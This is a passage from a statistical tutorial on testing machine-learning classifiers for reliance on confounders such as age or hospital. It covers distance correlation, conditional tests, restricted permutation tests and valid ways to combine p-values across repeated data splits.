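No shuffle of these three patients' scores gives a dCor² below 0.32, and moving the low score to the youngest or oldest patient raises it to 0.79. The 0.32 is therefore not evidence that their scores depend on age. Sixty patients with the same pattern, 20 at each age, also have a dCor² of 0.32, but shuffling their scores lowers it to about 0.02 on average. With 999 shuffles, p would almost certainly be 0.001.

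The test follows the permutation procedure from the first section, with dCov² as the statistic. The analyst computes and centres the tables only once, because shuffling the ages just reorders the rows and columns of the age table. Each shuffle still requires a pass through a whole table, so the time per shuffle grows with n², as does the memory. At 8 bytes per number, a table for 2,000 test cases takes 32 megabytes, and one for 20,000 takes 3.2 gigabytes.

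Székely and colleagues also offer a test that needs no shuffling. It rejects independence at the 5% level if

n × dCov² / (mean age distance × mean score distance) > 3.84.

In large samples its false-positive rate is at most 5%, and often far lower, so it misses some dependences that shuffling would detect. For the 60 patients the ratio is 15, so shuffling is unnecessary.

In their simulations, Székely and colleagues tested two sets of five variables for independence at the 10% level, with samples of 25 to 100. The permutation test rejected between 9.6% and 10.7% of true null hypotheses, even when the data contained extreme outliers. A classical likelihood-ratio test, which assumes normal data, rejected up to 31%. When the data were normal and the two sets weakly correlated, the permutation test had almost as much power as the classical one.

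### Why zero means independence

If both variables have finite means, the population value of dCor is zero if and only if they are independent. The proof uses characteristic functions, which give the average, at each frequency, of a wave evaluated at a variable's values. A variable's characteristic function determines its distribution, and two variables are independent exactly when their joint characteristic function equals the product of their separate ones. The population value of dCov² is a weighted sum, over all frequencies, of the squared differences between the joint function and that product, so it is zero only if the two are equal.

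Székely and colleagues chose weights with an infinite total, which make the coefficient the same in any units. With a finite total, measuring both variables in larger units would push the coefficient towards the squared Pearson correlation, which can be close to zero even when the variables have a U-shaped dependence.

Changing units does not affect dCor, but a nonlinear transformation does. Ranks, probabilities and log odds from the same classifier give different values of dCor, although the population value is zero for all three if score and age are independent. The analyst should therefore choose one form of the score before looking at the results.

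### Diagnoses, hospitals and feature vectors

The calculation needs only a distance between any two cases. For diagnosis, the distance is 0 if two people have the same label and 1 if one is a patient and the other a control. For hospital, it is 0 if they come from the same hospital and 1 if they don't. If both variables are binary, dCor equals the absolute value of their ordinary correlation.

With one binary variable, the statistic has a simple interpretation. In a test of A ⊥ Y, the population value of dCov² is proportional to

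2 × (average age gap between a patient and a control) − (average gap between two patients) − (average gap between two controls).

Suppose someone matches patients and controls on average age only. Half the patients are 50 and half are 70, while every control is 60. The Spearman correlation between age and diagnosis is zero. The average age gap is 10 years between a patient and a control, 10 years between two randomly drawn patients, and 0 between two controls. The expression is therefore 2 × 10 − 10 − 0 = 10 years, and a distance correlation test would detect the mismatch.

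For a vector of features, the distance between two cases is the square root of the sum of their squared differences across features. The table of pairwise distances is the same size for 5 features or 5,000, and the method gives one joint test of X ⊥ A. A feature measured in thousands would dominate the distance over one measured in fractions, so the analyst should first rescale the features to equal spread.

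### When there are many features

The plain estimate of dCor is too high in finite samples, and the error grows with the number of features. With 100 cases and features unrelated to age, the estimate is about 0.18 for one normally distributed feature and about 0.42 for thousands of independent ones. It approaches 1 when two unrelated sets each contain a very large number of variables.

In many dimensions, any two cases are about equally far apart, so the distance table has zeros on the diagonal, where each case is compared with itself, and nearly the same number everywhere else. Centring turns these into large negative numbers on the diagonal and tiny positive ones elsewhere. The diagonal of the age table is also mostly negative, so the products on the diagonal are mostly positive and inflate the average of the products.

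Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities*, correct the bias by changing the centring. For two different cases i and j, the centred distance becomes

distance − (sum of row i)/(n − 2) − (sum of column j)/(n − 2) + (sum of table)/((n − 1)(n − 2)).

The corrected estimator sets the diagonal of each centred distance matrix to zero and divides the sum of the products by n(n − 3) instead of n². Its centring removes any constant shared by all distances between different cases. The corrected covariance averages exactly zero under independence. It is sometimes negative, so the analyst should report the corrected dCor² without taking its square root.

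A permutation test is still valid despite the bias, because the shuffled copies have the same bias as the real data. However, the bias distorts comparisons between dCor values. A network layer with 2,000 values will have a higher plain dCor with age than a layer with 20, even if neither contains any information about age.

Even with the correction, the statistic becomes less sensitive to many kinds of dependence as the number of features grows. With p unrelated features of equal spread, the standard deviation of the distances is only about 1/√(2p) of their mean, or 10% for 50 features and 1% for 5,000. Over such a narrow range, a distance is almost a linear function of its square, so the feature distances behave like squared distances, which by themselves detect only linear dependence.

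Because age is a single number, the distances between ages still vary widely, and the test can detect a change in a feature's average with age even if the change is nonlinear. But it has little power if age affects only a feature's spread, or only the way two features vary together. If the confounder is a vector of many measurements, the test detects little beyond linear correlations.

The features of a real network are often strongly correlated, which makes both problems milder. An analyst can judge how severe the problems are by dividing the standard deviation of the feature distances by the mean distance. If the ratio is only a few per cent, the analyst can compute dCov² between age and each feature separately, add up the results, and compare the total with the totals obtained after shuffling the ages. This gives a single p-value and remains sensitive to changes in spread, but it can't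 detect information about age that is present only in combinations of features.

### Holding a diagnosis fixed

The tests so far are of plain independence, so they reject R ⊥ A even for an age-blind classifier if patients are older than controls. To test R ⊥ A | Y when the outcome is a diagnosis, the simplest method is to compute dCov² separately among patients and among controls, multiply each value by the size of its group, and add the two. Shuffling ages within each diagnosis, as in the previous section, then gives an exact test. Since dCov² is never negative, opposite effects in the two groups can't cancel.

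The same calculation works for features, with the feature vectors in place of the scores. The calculation requires the confounder to vary within each class. In the voice data from the first section, every Canadian participant was a patient, so the controls cannot show whether scores differ between Canadians and others. When one variable is constant, there is nothing to test, but software may still report a distance correlation of 0, which is the convention in *DISCO*.

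A continuous outcome, such as symptom severity, has no classes. Two extensions of distance correlation handle this case, and their names are easy to confuse.

### Partial distance correlation

Let D stand for the bias-corrected dCor². Székely and Rizzo define the partial distance correlation as

D(R, A | Y) = [D(R, A) − D(R, Y) D(A, Y)] / √([1 − D(R, Y)²] [1 − D(A, Y)²]).

The formula has the same form as the partial Spearman correlation. It treats each centred table as one long list of numbers and subtracts the best-fitting multiple of the severity table from each of the score and age tables. This removes only a linear relation between the tables of distances, just as the partial Spearman correlation removes only a linear relation between ranks.

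A value of zero is therefore not the same as conditional independence, and Székely and Rizzo give a counterexample in each direction. In one, score and age each equal severity plus separate noise, and all three are normal. R ⊥ A | Y holds, but D(R, A) is 0.2062 and the other two values are 0.4319, so the partial distance correlation is

(0.2062 − 0.4319²) / (1 − 0.4319²) = 0.024.

In the other example, three normal variables have correlations of 0.224 between score and age and 0.493 between each of these and severity. The partial distance correlation is exactly zero, but Pearson's partial correlation is −0.025, so score and age are dependent given severity.

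These discrepancies are small, and Chaibub Neto and colleagues consider a test of zero partial distance correlation a good approximation in practice. The p-value is a more serious problem. The standard test removes the outcome's part from the score and age tables, then shuffles one of them freely. Its flaw is easiest to see with squared distances, for which D is essentially the squared Pearson correlation. The numerator is then

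ρ(R, A)² − ρ(R, Y)² ρ(A, Y)² = [ρ(R, A) − ρ(R, Y) ρ(A, Y)] × [ρ(R, A) + ρ(R, Y) ρ(A, Y)].

Suppose all relations are linear and R ⊥ A | Y holds. The difference in the first bracket varies around zero by an amount proportional to 1/√n, while the sum in the other bracket stays near 2ρ(R, Y) ρ(A, Y), so the numerator also varies in proportion to 1/√n. Free shuffling breaks all the links between the two tables, so the numerator in the shuffled copies shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n. In a large sample, almost any positive numerator therefore exceeds the numerators in nearly all the copies, and the numerator is positive about half the time. If the score and age have correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 with the outcome, a test on 1,000 cases would reject about 40% of true null hypotheses.

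Ordinary distances have the same flaw. When the outcome is a diagnosis, there are only two groups to fit, so conditional independence makes the population value exactly zero. But if score and age are both related to the diagnosis, the false-positive rate still approaches one half as the sample grows.

Székely and Rizzo's simulations could not have revealed this. They measured false-positive rates of 4.8% to 5.2% at the 5% level, but on data in which none of the three variables were related, whereas a confounder test has to work when the outcome is related to both of the others. Their test also had more power than a partial correlation when all three variables were correlated, but that could be because it rejects too easily.

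An analyst can keep the statistic but replace the free shuffling with a method from the previous section, either shuffling within each diagnosis or, for a continuous outcome, the conditional permutation test.

### Conditional distance correlation

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2015), in *Conditional Distance Correlation*, took a different approach. Their measure compares people with similar severity and averages the results over the whole range. For each person i in turn:

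1. Give every person k a weight that falls as their severity moves away from that of person i, and scale the weights to add up to 1. A Gaussian kernel is the usual choice.
2. Centre the age and score tables as before, but use weighted means.
3. Multiply matching entries and take their weighted average, in which the entry for persons k and l has weight w_k × w_l. This is the local dCov².
4. Divide by the local distance variances to get a local dCor².

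The conditional distance correlation is the average of the local values. *DISCO* proves that, for numerical variables and vectors with finite means, its population value is zero if and only if R ⊥ A | Y. If the weights are equal within a diagnosis and zero outside it, each local value is the distance correlation within that diagnosis.

The estimate depends on the kernel's bandwidth (also called its lengthscale). With a bandwidth of 10 points, someone 10 points away has 61% of the weight of someone with identical severity, and someone 20 points away has 14%. A wide bandwidth causes the same problem as the wide bands in the previous section. Suppose the average age and the average score both rise by 0.2 of their remaining standard deviation for every 10 points of severity. A bandwidth of 10 then creates a spurious local correlation of about 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Halving the bandwidth reduces this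 to about 0.01, but also halves the number of people who effectively contribute to each local value.

*Package {cdcsis}*, by Hu, Huang and colleagues, provides the measure and its test in R. According to the package's help page on RDocumentation, the default bandwidth for a single conditioning variable comes from R's standard rule of thumb for density estimates. For 1,000 people spread evenly from 0 to 100, that rule gives about 6.5 points. The rule uses only the spread of Y and the sample size, not how steeply age and score change with severity. Repeating the test with half the bandwidth is a sensible check. If the dependence disappears, it may have been an artefact of the wider bandwidth, though the test also has less power at the narrower one.

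The package computes the p-value with a local bootstrap. For each person, it draws a new score from people with similar severity and, separately, a new age from people with similar severity. This preserves the links with severity and breaks any other link between score and age. The default is 99 repetitions, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, which is too coarse when correcting for many tests. The local bootstrap is also only approximate, because "similar" again depends on a bandwidth. Like pairing, the test works less well with several conditioning variables. Zhang and Suzuki (2023), in *Extending Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion for Testing Conditional Independence*, describe poor performance with many conditioning variables as a common problem of existing tests.

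### Saving memory

Computed directly for everyone at once, the conditional version needs a separate pair of centred tables for each of the n people, or n³ numbers. For 1,000 cases that is a billion numbers per variable. In *DISCO*, Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger avoid this with an estimator called sDISCO, which never builds the centred tables. When the product of two centred distances is multiplied out, most terms cancel, and the local dCov² reduces to

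(average product of the two distances) + (product of the two average distances) − 2 × (average over people of the product of their own two average distances),

where every average uses the local weights. The three patients from the start of the section, with equal weights, show that this works: 36/81 + 32/81 − 2 × 30/81 = 8/81, as before.

The analyst can compute these averages for all n people by multiplying n × n tables. This gives exactly the same result, but memory use grows with n² instead of n³. The arithmetic still grows with n³, although graphics processors do this kind of multiplication very quickly. Kavak and colleagues trained a network on face photographs, with conditional distance correlation as part of the training objective, and timed one pass through the photographs. With 768 images per batch, the pass took 25 seconds using sDISCO and 42 seconds using the direct calculation.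 With 1,024 per batch, sDISCO took 29 seconds, while the direct calculation ran out of memory on a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory.

They also offer DISCO_m, which approximates the full average by averaging the local values over a random subset of people, 20% of each batch in their experiments. DISCO_m ran out of memory at 768 images.

Anyone who writes their own fast version should check it against the slower calculation from the definition on a few cases. The first version of sDISCO contained a mathematical error that carried over into its code, though its reported figures would not have looked wrong to a reader. Correcting the error raised the accuracy of a face-direction classifier from 0.694 to 0.770 and lowered another model's R² from 0.788 to 0.751.

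### Rank correlations first

Because distance correlation is slow, Chaibub Neto and colleagues use it only as a second check. They first test each of the five relations among R, A and Y with plain or partial Spearman correlations. If the rank test rejects independence, they stop there. If it doesn't, they run a distance correlation test, which can also detect non-monotonic dependence. They accept independence only if both tests fail to reject it.

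In each adjusted pattern in the second section, only one of the five relations is an independence, so if an adjustment has worked, the other four should need no distance test. Over 30 data splits with 1,000 shuffles per test, this cuts the number of shuffles from 150,000 to 30,000. In the phone study, the second check changed the conclusion about one adjustment method.

The two-stage rule protects against missed dependences, but it can't correct a false rejection by the rank test, because the analyst then never runs the distance test. The false rejection of R ⊥ Y | A in the third section, caused by a curved relation, would therefore stand. When the conditioning variable is continuous, the first stage needs a test that allows for curved relations, such as GCM.

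The rule can also reject a true null hypothesis at either of two stages. If each test has a false-positive rate of 5%, the combined rate can reach 10%. A cut-off of 0.025 at each stage keeps it to 5%. This correction is not enough for the two conditional relations if the second stage uses the partial distance correlation with its standard p-value, which can reject a true null hypothesis 40% of the time. The within-class test is a better second stage for R ⊥ A | Y when the outcome is a diagnosis. For R ⊥ Y | A, the analyst can use conditional distance correlation, conditioning on age.

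### Models trained to minimise the statistic

Kavak and colleagues developed their estimators for training, not testing. They add the conditional distance correlation between the network's predictions and the nuisance variables, given the outcome, to the quantity that training minimises:

prediction error + λ × sDISCO(R, A | Y).

A larger λ penalizes the network more heavily for predictions that depend on the confounder. The penalty needs the confounder only during training, and the trained network predicts from X alone.

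A low conditional distance correlation on the training data is weak evidence that such a network ignores the confounder, because training adjusted the network to lower that number. Some of the reduction may be specific to the training cases or to the estimate, which uses one bandwidth and one batch of cases at a time. If the penalty applies to hundreds of internal features instead of the prediction, the network could keep information about age in the features' spread, where distance correlation hardly detects it.

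The check should therefore use new cases and a different statistic. One option is a kernel test, such as the one by Zhang and Suzuki. Another is to compare both the average and the spread of the scores across age groups within each diagnosis. Shuffling ages within the diagnosis gives a valid p-value for this comparison. The analyst should also test whether R still depends on Y, since a network that gives everyone the same score satisfies R ⊥ A | Y.

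Kavak and colleagues judged the trained networks by their performance on separate test data, which for most datasets they had balanced to remove the bias, rather than by their own statistic. In one simulation, the network predicted a shape's vertical position, with horizontal position as the confounder. They moved shapes sideways and recorded how far the prediction changed. The average change was 0.058 for the sDISCO network and 0.084 for one trained with an adversarial method, which penalises features that let a second model predict the confounder. The outcome's standard deviation was 0.2, so after training against the confounder, moving a shape sideways still shifted the prediction by more than a quarter of a standard deviation on average.

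## Shuffling labels within confounder groups and retraining

The tests so far examine a classifier after training. An older approach retrains the classifier many times on shuffled labels to measure how well it can do when only the confounder connects the features with the labels. This restricted permutation shuffles labels only among people with the same value of the confounder, such as those in the same age band.

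### The algorithm

1. Split the data into a training part and a test part. Train the classifier on the real labels and record its test performance, for example its AUC.
2. Group the people by A. Shuffle the labels within each group, separately in the training part and the test part, and leave X and A where they are.
3. Train a new classifier on the shuffled training labels and measure its performance on the shuffled test labels.
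4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

The table compares this shuffle with a free one, which lets labels move between groups.

| Association | Shuffling within age groups | Free shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Features with age | kept | kept |
| Labels with age | kept | destroyed |
| Labels with features, among people of the same age | destroyed | destroyed |

The confounder has to be categorical, so the analyst must divide a continuous one such as age into bands. To handle several confounders at once, the analyst can combine their categories. In *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018) sorted participants in the Parkinson's phone study into six groups, with three age bands for each sex.

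Bands that are too broad make the shuffled performance too low, so some of the age signal is mistaken for a disease signal. In a band from 18 to 58, for example, patients are still older than controls, and shuffling removes that difference. Chaibub Neto and colleagues tried between two and five age bands. Two bands missed much of the age signal, and going from four to five made no difference. Adding bands until the shuffled performance stops rising is a reasonable check, as long as each band still contains enough patients and controls to shuffle.

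### Testing for information beyond the confounder

Rao and colleagues used the algorithm to test whether models trained on brain scans had learned anything about the outcome beyond the confounder. The null hypothesis is that the scans X and the outcome Y are independent given the confounder A (X ⊥ Y | A). The test is exact for a categorical confounder, for the same reason that shuffling ages within each diagnosis is exact. The p-value is the share of runs that perform at least as well as the run with the real labels, counting that run itself.

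In one experiment they predicted scores on a dementia questionnaire, with gender as the confounder. In the other they predicted age, with the hospital that made the scan as the confounder. They chose training samples in which the outcome was associated with the confounder, and test samples in which it was not. With 500 runs, all their models performed better than chance, so they had learned something predictive from the scans beyond gender or hospital.

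*Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) reports the test's results on simulated data, where the answer is known. In one dataset, the confounder and outcome had a correlation of 0.8, and the features responded to both. The shuffled AUC was close to 0.9, but none of the 10,000 shuffles reached the real AUC of about 0.98. In another dataset, the features responded only to the confounder, and the real AUC of 0.75 was well within the range of the shuffled values (p = 0.59).

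Retraining is unnecessary for a finished classifier with separate test cases. The analyst can keep the scores, shuffle the test labels within each age group, and recompute the performance, which gives an exact test of R ⊥ Y | A. Retraining is needed if the scores come from cross-validation, where each person's score depends on other people's labels, or if the question is about the training procedure rather than one particular classifier.

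Retraining can also give a misleading answer if it omits a step of the original training. The age-blind classifier from the first section is 70% accurate. With its scores fixed, shuffling the labels within age groups gives an average accuracy of 57%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the test easily detects the disease signal. But if the features also reveal age, and the developers had taken steps to stop the classifier from using it, a classifier retrained without those steps could reach 70% on the shuffled labels by detecting age. The original would then seem to have learned nothing about disease.

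### Measuring how much the confounder contributes

Chaibub Neto and colleagues also used the shuffled performance to measure confounding. They reasoned that if shuffling leaves only the association that runs through age, the average shuffled AUC should show how much of the performance comes from age. An average of 0.5 would mean that the classifier had not learned the confounding signal.

In the phone study, the real AUC was above 0.81 and the shuffled AUCs centred on about 0.7. They estimated an "unconfounded" AUC with the formula

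(real AUC − mean shuffled AUC) × (SD after free shuffling / SD after restricted shuffling) + 0.5,

which gave about 0.66. After they matched patients and controls on age and sex, the shuffled AUCs centred on 0.5. After weighting, the average was closer to 0.5 than before but still clearly above it.

They also proposed a p-value for the difference between the average shuffled AUC and 0.5. The standard error of the average shrinks as the number of shuffles grows, so an analyst could make any tiny difference significant by running more shuffles. To prevent this, Chaibub Neto set the number of shuffles equal to the number of test cases. Analysts can then no longer choose the p-value, but the test remains extremely sensitive to small differences. The phone study's test set had 331 patients and 1,255 controls, so the rule requires 1,586 retrainings. An average shuffled AUC of 0.501 would then give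 a p-value of about 0.01, compared with 0.29 for 100 retrainings.

### Why the measure is biased

The age-blind classifier shows a more basic problem. Suppose its features respond only to disease, so age contributes nothing to its accuracy. The average shuffled accuracy should then be 50%, but it is 57%.

The extra 7 points come from the disease. Among older people, 80% of the labels are "patient", so an older patient has an 80% chance of receiving a "patient" label in the shuffle, and a younger control has the same chance of receiving a "control" label. Across all 600 people, the shuffled label matches the real one 68% of the time. A classifier trained on the shuffled labels can still learn to recognise the disease, and it will match those labels in 0.68 × 70% + 0.32 × 30% = 57% of cases. The correction formula, applied to accuracy, would lower the classifier's 70% to about 66%, even though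 it needed no correction.

Ferrari, Retico and Bacciu found the same fault by simulation in *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019). They generated data in which the supposed confounder was associated with the outcome but had no effect that could mislead the classifier. The average shuffled AUC should have stayed at 0.5, but it rose steadily as they strengthened the association, and once the association was strong enough, the test wrongly indicated confounding.

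Later work by Chaibub Neto and colleagues in 2019 gives the size of the bias. Let Y* stand for the labels after a restricted permutation. Their theorem is that the covariance between a feature and the shuffled labels, averaged over shuffles, is

E[Cov(X, Y*)] = Cov(X, Y) − Cov(X, Y | A) = Cov(X, A) Cov(Y, A) / Var(A).

The proof starts from the definition of the partial covariance, which for any shuffled copy gives

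Cov(X, Y*) = Cov(X, Y* | A) + Cov(X, A) Cov(Y*, A) / Var(A).

Within each age group, the shuffled labels are unrelated to the features on average, so the first term on the right averages to zero. Shuffling keeps each label in its age group, so Cov(Y*, A) equals Cov(Y, A) in every copy. Substituting both results gives the theorem.

Setting the first term to zero requires either a two-valued confounder or linear relations, an assumption Chaibub Neto mentioned in a footnote in 2018. In the third section's example of a rare disease of old age, with three age groups and strongly curved relations, the shuffled covariance averages 0.08, while the formula gives 0.06. The formula is inaccurate in this example, but the shuffling still holds age fixed correctly.

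To see what the average measures, take the first section's linear model again, where θ and β are the direct effects of age and disease on the feature and γ is the effect of age on disease. The association between feature and disease is β + θγ, of which θγ is the spurious part due to age. The theorem gives

E[Cov(X, Y*)] = (θ + βγ) × γ = θγ + βγ².

The second term is the bias. Suppose age has no effect on the feature (θ = 0), disease has an effect of 0.5, and the link between age and disease (γ) is also 0.5. The true spurious part is 0, but the method gives 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125, a quarter of the total association of 0.5. Whenever θ is zero, the share wrongly attributed to age is γ², so a link of 0.9 would make a feature that age doesn't affect look 81% confounded.

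The bias can also hide confounding. If β and γ are both 0.5 and θ is −0.25, the shuffled average is zero, even though age contributes −0.125 to the association. The measure is correct if disease has no effect on the feature, or if age and disease are unrelated. Age and disease were unrelated in the phone study's matched sample, but a test of A ⊥ Y would have confirmed that without any retraining.

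Chaibub Neto had already proved the first half of the theorem in 2018 and interpreted the shuffled average as the association due exclusively to the confounder. The algebra was right, but it describes only associations. Older people more often have the disease, and the disease changes how they walk, so age can statistically account for part of the association between walking and disease even if the classifier has learned nothing about age.

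The same algebra supports the test by Rao and colleagues. The gap between the real covariance and the shuffled average is the partial covariance, β(1 − γ²), which is zero only if disease has no direct effect on the feature. So an analyst can use the shuffled performances as a null distribution for detecting a disease signal, but their average doesn't measure the amount of confounding.

### Objections and later use

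Chaibub Neto and colleagues concluded that the average generally should not be used to estimate a confounder's contribution, and they replaced it with tests of the five relations among R, A and Y. They still allow restricted permutations for purely associational tasks, such as some in computer vision.

Spisak objects that the permutation approach fails to control false positives, requires refitting the model, and needs modification for non-categorical variables. To support the claim about false positives, Spisak cites research on balanced permutations, which build each new group from equal numbers of the original patients and controls. Balanced permutations exclude the real arrangement of the labels, but shuffling within age groups includes it, so this evidence does not count against the test by Rao and colleagues. The measure of confounding does produce false positives, but for a different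 reason, which Ferrari and colleagues found.

The objection about computing time applies to both uses. Spisak's own autism model used ten outer and ten inner folds of cross-validation to choose among three settings, which takes 310 model fits. Repeating that for 1,000 shuffles would take 310,000 fits, while the conditional permutation test needs none beyond the original 310.

Ferrari and colleagues proposed the Confounding Index, a different measure that also requires retraining. They build training sets in which the link between a two-valued confounder and the outcome ranges from absent to complete. They test each classifier on cases with the link in the same direction and on cases with the link reversed. The index is the gap between the two AUCs, averaged over all strengths of the link. They calculate it for both directions of the link in training and keep the larger value, provided that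 the AUCs rise and fall steadily as the link gets stronger. A confounder with no effect on the features should score about 0, even if it is strongly associated with the outcome in the original data. The index therefore measures how easily a biased sample could mislead this type of classifier, not how much the existing sample did, and it has no p-value.

Researchers still use restricted permutations to choose which variables to adjust for. Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, residualised simulated features on different sets of variables, trained random forests, and used restricted permutations to measure the remaining bias. Adjusting for an inappropriate variable or even a true confounder sometimes increased the bias, and adjusting for a proxy of a confounder did not always help. They recommend measuring the bias for each set of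 variables as a whole, because one variable can suppress or amplify the bias from another.

That advice is sensible, but the theorem gives a reason to distrust restricted permutations for ranking the sets. A linearly residualised feature has no covariance with the variables it was adjusted for, so its average shuffled covariance is zero whether or not the adjustment was good. Such a feature can still depend on age among people with the same diagnosis, as the second section showed. A random forest may pick up nonlinear effects that residualisation did not remove, so shuffled performance above chance is a useful warning. However, performance at chance does not show that the adjustment worked. If suitable data exist, a more direct comparison is to test each adjusted model on cases in which the confounder and outcome are related as they are in the target population, as Rao and colleagues did.

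## Testing over random data splits

The tests in the earlier sections need cases that the classifier did not train on, and most studies get them by splitting their data at random. But each split gives a slightly different classifier and a different p-value. An analyst who tries 30 splits has 30 p-values and needs a way to reach one conclusion without raising the false-positive rate.

### What a random split preserves

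A random split leaves any bias in the sample in both the training and test parts, and repeating the split doesn't change that. Suppose a study has scans of 500 patients and 500 controls from two hospitals. One hospital scanned 90% of the patients, and the other scanned 90% of the controls. A classifier that detects only the hospital is 90% accurate. A random test set of 300 people has nearly the same proportions, so the classifier's accuracy on it will usually be between 87% and 93%. Repeating the split 100 times gives 100 figures close to 90%. These look like strong evidence that the classifier works, but it is only 50% accurate on a sample where each hospital contributes equal numbers of patients and controls.

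Testing R ⊥ A | Y on any one of these splits would show that the classifier relies on the hospital. About 15 of the 150 test patients come from the southern hospital, and their scores are completely different from those of the other 135.

The imbalance reduces power if the reliance is weaker. Within each diagnosis, the variance of the hospital variable is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, compared with 0.25 for an even division. For a weak linear dependence, the 300 test cases therefore give about as much power as 108 evenly divided ones.

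### One classifier or a training procedure

A test on one set of held-out cases applies to one fitted classifier, so it is the relevant test when a hospital is about to use a particular classifier. Spisak designed the partial and full confounder tests for testing a single fitted classifier. The analyst should use all the held-out cases at once, since drawing random subsets of them adds no information.

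Each repeated split trains a new classifier, so each p-value applies to a different classifier. Together, the p-values can test the null hypothesis that the training procedure produces scores satisfying R ⊥ A | Y whichever training part it receives. A rejection means that at least some of the resulting classifiers depend on age in a way that the diagnosis doesn't explain, but it doesn't identify which ones. Developers also often train the final classifier on all the data, so the classifier they will use is not among those tested, and no cases remain for testing it.

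Of the five relations from the second section, A ⊥ Y needs no splits because it does not involve the classifier. A single test on the whole sample is enough, unless the analyst matches or weights each split separately.

### Why the p-values are dependent

With a 70/30 split, each case has a 70% chance of landing in any given training set, so two training sets share 70% of their cases on average, and two test sets share 30%. Because of this overlap, the p-values from different splits are not independent evidence.

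The consequences are easiest to calculate for A ⊥ Y. Suppose an analyst computes the correlation between age and diagnosis in 30 test parts, and the true correlation is zero. Because two test parts share 30% of their cases, their estimates have a correlation of about 0.3. Relative to the variance of a single estimate, the variance of the average is 0.3 + 0.7/30 = 0.323. An ordinary t-test treats the 30 estimates as independent and estimates this variance as about 0.7/30 = 0.023. The true standard deviation of the average is 3.7 times the one the test uses, so the test rejects the true null hypothesis almost 60% of the time. With 100 splits, the rate is about 76%.

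Counting significant splits has the same flaw. If 30 one-sided tests were independent and every null hypothesis were true, five or more would be significant at the 5% level only 1.6% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3 between the test statistics, this would happen about 9% of the time.

Cross-validation has a similar problem. It divides the data into several parts called folds and tests each fold with a model trained on the others, so the training sets overlap. In *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, Aggul (2026) compared neural networks over eight folds and treated the significance tests as only descriptive, partly because of this overlap.

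Averaging the p-values and comparing the average with 0.05 can double the false-positive rate. For example, suppose two p-values add up to 0.10 whenever the first is below 0.10, and are equal otherwise. Each is valid on its own, because it falls below any cut-off exactly as often as it should. But their average is 0.05 whenever the first is below 0.10, which happens 10% of the time. Real splits are unlikely to follow this pattern, but a rule that is valid under every form of dependence has to allow for it. Guo and Shah (2023) prove in *Rank-transformed subsampling* that comparing an average of normally distributed test statistics with the usual threshold can also double the false-positive rate.

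Reporting only a favourable split is worse, and in a confounder test the favourable result is often a large p-value. Suppose a classifier depends on age given the diagnosis, and a test on one split detects this 80% of the time. If the test statistics from different splits have a correlation of 0.3, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of ten splits gives p > 0.05. A developer who reports only that split can make the classifier appear not to depend on age given the diagnosis.

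### Valid ways to combine p-values

Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann (2008), in *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression*, call reliance on a single random split a "p-value lottery". They split the data repeatedly to choose variables for a regression and proposed combining the resulting p-values by taking a quantile, such as the median. Doubling the median gives a p-value that is valid under any dependence between the splits.

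To see why, suppose there are five p-values and the null hypothesis is true. Each has at most a probability x of being x or smaller, so on average at most 5x of them are that small. The median is x or smaller only if at least three of them are. The probability of this is at most 5x/3, because otherwise the average number would exceed 5x. The p-values don't need to be independent. For five p-values, the factor can be 5/3 instead of 2, which is the form that *MATCH* (2026) gives for the median rule. The same reasoning for the smallest p-value gives a factor of 5, which is the Bonferroni correction.

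The table applies several rules to the p-values 0.01, 0.03, 0.04, 0.20 and 0.60.

| Rule | Calculation | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 5 × 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Twice the median | 2 × 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Median with the exact factor | 5/3 × 0.04 | 0.067 |
| Twice the average | 2 × 0.176 | 0.35 |
| Best quantile, corrected for the search | 4 × 0.05 | 0.20 |

Only Bonferroni reaches the 5% level, and only just, so the analyst has to choose a rule before seeing the p-values. Meinshausen and colleagues warn that searching for the best quantile afterwards is invalid. Their correction for the search multiplies the result by 1 − log(0.05), or about 4, if the analyst considers quantiles down to the 5th percentile.

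The median rule also gives a valid test based on counting splits. Rejecting the null hypothesis when at least half of the splits have p ≤ 0.025 keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5%, because twice the median p-value is then at most 0.05. Rejecting when a majority of splits have p ≤ 0.05 guarantees only a rate of at most 10%.

Which rule has more power depends on how the p-values are distributed across splits. If a training procedure produces an age-dependent classifier on only 6 of 30 splits, the median will probably miss it, whereas Bonferroni needs only one p-value below 0.0017. If most splits give moderately small p-values, the median does better. In simulations with 20 repetitions on 200 cases, *MATCH* found that Bonferroni had the second-highest power, behind the Cauchy combination, which averages tan((0.5 − p)π). False-positive rates were close to the nominal level in those settings,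 but the Cauchy combination isn't guaranteed to control them under arbitrary dependence. *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) reports that Bonferroni is unstable, sometimes giving very small combined p-values and sometimes very large ones in the same setting.

*Combining exchangeable p-values* (Gasparin, Wang and Ramdas, 2024) improves on these rules for p-values that are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order, as is the case for repeated random splits. After each split, the analyst doubles the average of the p-values so far. The combined p-value is the smallest of these doubled averages. If the five p-values arrived in the order 0.20, 0.01, 0.60, 0.03, 0.04, the doubled averages would be 0.40, 0.21, 0.54, 0.42 and 0.35, so the combined p-value would be 0.21, compared with 0.35 from doubling the average of all five. The analyst can stop after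 any split, but must keep the p-values in the order in which the splits produced them. Sorting them from smallest to largest first would give 0.02, which is not a valid p-value.

### When a combined test is weaker than a single split

These guarantees reduce power. Guo and Shah illustrate this with a model in which each split gives a normally distributed test statistic. Suppose a single split detects a real dependence half the time, and the statistics from two splits have a correlation of 0.5. By their formulas, two analysts who split the same data differently would reach opposite conclusions a third of the time. Averaging the statistics from 200 splits reduces disagreements to about 2.5% and raises the power to 75%, if the analyst knows the correct threshold for the average. Doubling the usual threshold, which is safe when the dependence between the statistics is unknown, reduces the power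 to 1%.

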